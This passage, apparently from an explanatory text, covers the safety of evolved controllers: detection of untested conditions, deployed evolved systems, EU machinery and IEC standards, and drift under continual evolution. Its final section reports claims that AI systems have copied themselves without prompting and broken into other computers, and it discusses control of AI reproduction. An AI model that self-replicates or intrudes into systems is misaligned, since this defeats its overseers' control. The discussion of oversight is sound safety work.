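The guards react to the level, so they may respond too late to warn that the controller has entered untested conditions. The simplest early warning is a range check. If the inflow never exceeded 0.8 in the tests, software can raise an alarm the first time it exceeds that value in service.

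A range check misses new combinations of familiar values. The tests may have included a level of 1.9 m and an inflow of 1, but never together. A finer check divides each input into, say, ten ranges and records which combinations the tests covered. The tank's two inputs give 100 combinations, which a test set can easily cover, but eight inputs would give 100 million, so the tests will miss most of them and the alarm may sound constantly.

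Even a good detector can produce too many false alarms. If the controller runs once a second and the detector wrongly flags one step in 1,000, it produces 86 false alarms a day. If a truly unfamiliar condition occurs once a day, only about one alarm in 87 is genuine, and the operators will soon stop checking them. Waiting for three flagged steps in a row would cut the false alarms to one in about 32 years if the errors were independent, but real sensor errors tend to persist from one step to the next, so the improvement would be smaller. Waiting also delays the alarm by two steps, during which the tank can gain 20 cm.

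The engineers can also compare the tank's measured level with the level the equation predicts. Suppose the valve is 83% open and its capacity has fallen from 1.2 to 0.96. The tank then loses 2 cm less per step than predicted, which adds up to 20 cm over ten steps. If the level sensor has random errors of about 1 cm, the difference between two readings has an error of about 1.4 cm, however many steps lie between them. An inflow meter that is wrong by 2% of the maximum adds 2 cm of error over ten steps. An alarm threshold of 10 cm over ten steps therefore separates the scaled valve from ordinary measurement error, but a check on single steps would probably miss the fault.

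An alarm should trigger a safe action as well as a message. If the inflow is unfamiliar, software can return control to the old program. If a valve has lost capacity, changing programs won't help, and the engineers need to reduce the inflow until somebody has cleaned the valve.

### Three evolved systems in use

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission launched three small satellites in March 2006 with antennas that a computer had evolved. Hornby, Lohn and Linden describe the work in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (2011). The search varied the shape of a bent wire, and a simulator calculated how well each shape would send and receive. The first evolved design met the original requirements. Then NASA changed the planned orbit, so the satellites had to communicate at angles where that antenna was weak. The team changed the fitness function,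 ran the search again and had a new antenna within about a month. The new design passed NASA's flight hardware tests and flew on the mission.

The episode shows an advantage of evolutionary search, since engineers could meet a new requirement just by changing how designs were scored and running the search again. It is weaker evidence about controllers, because an antenna makes no decisions and engineers can measure how it radiates before launch.

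AlphaEvolve's best-known product in service helps to assign computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory while its processors are idle wastes those processors, so jobs should use the two in balance. Novikov and colleagues print the evolved rule, which scores each machine as

−(a + b + a/b + b/a)

where a is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and b is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. If a job would take half of both on one machine, the score is −3. If it would take half the processor capacity but only a tenth of the memory on another, the score is −5.8, so the first machine wins.

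Google's engineers tested the rule in a simulator on past workloads, then on recent ones that the search had not used. After the rule went into service, measurements across the data centres confirmed the simulated result that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. The engineers preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because it performed better and was easier to understand, debug, predict and deploy. They also limited its role to ranking the machines that the existing scheduler has already found to have room for a job, so even a bad rule could not put a job on a machine without enough capacity. Limiting the controller's authority over the tank serves the same purpose.

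Facebook's SapFix, described by Marginean, Bader and colleagues in *SapFix* (2019), repairs crashes in the company's apps. A companion tool, Sapienz, uses evolutionary search to find sequences of actions that crash an app. SapFix then tries to undo the change that caused the crash, applies a template based on earlier human repairs, or mutates the faulty code. It tests the patches and sends a promising one to an engineer, who must approve it before it goes into the product. The re-examination of GenProg, in which only 5 of 110 plausible patches were correct, is a good reason to require approval, although a busy reviewer can still approve a bad patch.

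None of these three accounts reports harm to a person, and there is no well-documented case of an evolved controller injuring somebody in service. This record is weak evidence of safety. Lehman observes that robot controllers usually move from simulation to reality in one-off experiments, under intensive supervision and in surroundings that resemble the simulator. These conditions prevent accidents, but they also mean that few evolved controllers have run for long among people. Harm may also be hard to see. Lehman's example is an evolved credit-scoring formula that relies on a borrower's race. Such a formula could treat thousands of people unfairly without any single event that looks like an accident.

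### What laws and standards require

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machinery and applies from 20 January 2027. It has special rules for "self-evolving behaviour". The strictest apply to parts that use machine learning to perform a safety function, meaning a protective measure whose failure could increase a risk. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists these parts among six categories that a third party must assess.

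On the tank, preventing an overflow is a safety function and keeping the level near 1.5 m is not. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction in the separate AI Act, where a system intended only for performance optimisation or automation has no safety function. This is a practical reason to evolve the controller but write the guards by hand. It applies only if the guards prevent the overflow, because a manufacturer who relies on the evolved controller for that has given it a safety function.

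The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a frozen program counts. Intertek (2025), a certification company, reads the term as covering machine-learning models that stopped learning before they went into service, because their unpredictability comes from training. This reading is not binding, but a manufacturer with an evolved guard would be wise to plan for an outside assessment even if the guard is frozen. The Regulation does not cover machines designed for temporary use in laboratory research.

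The Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write the new requirements, and the Regulation's existing safety requirements apply in the meantime. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems embedded in products also start to apply on 2 August 2028, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

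IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, ranks safety functions on four integrity levels, with level 4 the most demanding. For functions at level 2 or above, the 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults and against software that reconfigures itself while running. A developer who uses either must justify it to the assessor. The standard also forbids anyone to assume that a controller fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless the developer treats it as a safety system. If the controller fails that often and an independent guard fails one time in 100 when needed, an overflow occurs about once in 1,100 years. Because the guard provides most of the protection, the engineers don't need to prove that the evolved controller is almost perfect.

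ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, offers guidance on AI in safety systems but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes: technology for which existing safety standards are enough, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. It also classifies uses by how much the AI can affect safety, from making decisions inside a safety function to having no influence on it. A short, frozen tank program probably belongs in the first technology class, since an engineer can review it like any other code.

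| | Frozen controller | Controller that keeps adapting |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Faults and logic errors must not create hazards. The maker must keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. | The risk assessment must also cover foreseeable evolution. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Safety software must keep its decision data for a year. |
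| IEC 61508 (2010) | If it performs a safety function, it needs the same evidence as other safety software, and any later change needs an analysis of its effects. | In safety functions at level 2 or above, the standard advises against self-reconfiguring software. |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | A short, readable program can probably follow existing standards. | It probably needs additional methods, and adequate ones may not exist. |

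The Machinery Regulation also forbids a machine to change its own settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. A machine may still adapt, but the manufacturer has to show beforehand that no permitted change is dangerous.

### Controllers that keep evolving

An approval covers the program the assessor saw. If the tank's controller goes on evolving in service, the program running a year later may have little in common with the approved one. Regulators of medical AI have the same difficulty because they built their systems for products whose performance stays fixed, as *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* observes. Under the Machinery Regulation, an unplanned change that raises the risk and calls for new protective measures can count as a "substantial modification", which makes whoever carries it out responsible as a manufacturer.

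Safety can also disappear gradually. Suppose the engineers let a new version take over if its peak level in a simulated storm is at most 5 cm above its predecessor's. The first version peaks at 1.53 m and each later one is 3 cm worse. Every version passes, and the sixteenth update peaks at 2.01 m. Selection in dry weather does not prevent this, because a controller's behaviour in a storm does not affect its score. Gong and colleagues describe the same danger for a power grid, where a controller may improve under typical loads while its safety margin for rare events shrinks. They recommend scoring successive versions on a fixed test. For the tank, that test should compare each version with both its predecessor and the version the assessor approved.

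Gong and colleagues also suggest measuring whether selection favours risk. Suppose the search proposes two controllers equally often, one that fails in 10% of storms and one that fails in 30%, so the average proposal fails in 20%. If the second always scores better in everyday conditions and is selected, selection has added ten percentage points to the failure rate. Engineers can measure this only if they keep and test the rejected candidates too. If the added risk is large, they should correct the fitness function before changing how the search creates candidates.

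Faster search makes a bad score more dangerous. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, show this with a population whose members choose between two actions. In each generation, the first action succeeds with probability p and the second succeeds otherwise, and everyone who chose the wrong action leaves no offspring. The population grows fastest if a share p chooses the first action. If the share is f instead, the loss in growth per generation is

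p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose p is 0.7, but the evaluator assumes it is 0.9. A population that starts at f = 0.5 has a loss of 0.082. The evaluator's score for it keeps rising as it passes through the true optimum at 0.7, where the loss is zero, and moves on to 0.9, where the loss is 0.154, higher than at the start. Lo and Zhao prove that trying more variants only brings such a population to the wrong target sooner. Their model is far simpler than a real machine, but parent B succeeded in the twenty-step test for the same reason.

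The safest way to keep improving a controller is to run the search on a separate computer, using records from the real tank, and put each winning program through every stage of release. Engineers can then easily roll back a bad version on one tank, but they also have to trace any programs bred from it, because those may have inherited the fault and may be running on other tanks.

If a controller has to adapt more quickly, the engineers can let it adjust itself, but only within limits that a proof covers. Whenever the level is above 1 m, the program k × (h − 1) opens the valve at least as far as h − 1 does for any k of 1 or more, so the proof for h − 1 covers all of these programs. At full inflow, the level settles at 1.83 m if k is 1 and at 1.5 m if k is about 1.67. The machine could tune k between 1 and 3 for years without invalidating the proof, as long as the valve and sensor still behave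 as the proof assumes. The manufacturer would also have foreseen every such change.

### Who decides what gets copied

Some biologists worry about a larger loss of control. In *Evolvable AI: Threats of a New Major Transition in Evolution*, published in PNAS in 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argue that AI systems may soon undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Such systems could also inherit improvements that their predecessors had learned, without having to wait for lucky mutations. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the paper's main recommendation is that people keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction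 of AI systems. Eiben and colleagues proposed much the same for robots.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people still choose the benchmarks and decide what gets copied, which he calls domesticated evolution. That description fits all the systems in the previous sections that evolve towards a designer's score, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code.

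Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong too. As systems become more complex, people can judge them only by their behaviour, and behavioural tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have broken into other computers to do so. This copying did not result from evolution, but it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

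Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that people may not understand the systems they select, but points out that dog breeders managed without knowing genetics for thousands of years. Dogs remained under human control, which supports his point, but many pedigree breeds also carry inherited diseases that nobody wanted. In the tank example, 300 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 1%, whoever controls the copying. Human control of reproduction therefore reduces the danger of runaway evolution but does not make each product safe. Boudry does agree with Müller and colleagues that releasing self-replicating AI agents should be banned.

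Regulators would need a way to tell which systems such rules should cover. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking whether a system can create new instances of itself, pass on changes, generate variation, undergo selection and act on its environment. A tank controller that evolves in service arguably has all five properties, since its computer breeds new programs and the selected one moves a valve. The list is therefore a better guide to which systems need examination than to which are dangerous. Rana and Singh's release conditions are more selective. They include bans on unsupervised self-deployment and on systems acquiring cloud computing independently, as well as requirements for signed versions that people can revoke and shutdown tests planned in advance. The tank's engineers could meet all of these conditions by confining the search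 to one computer, approving each version themselves and checking regularly that they can switch it off.
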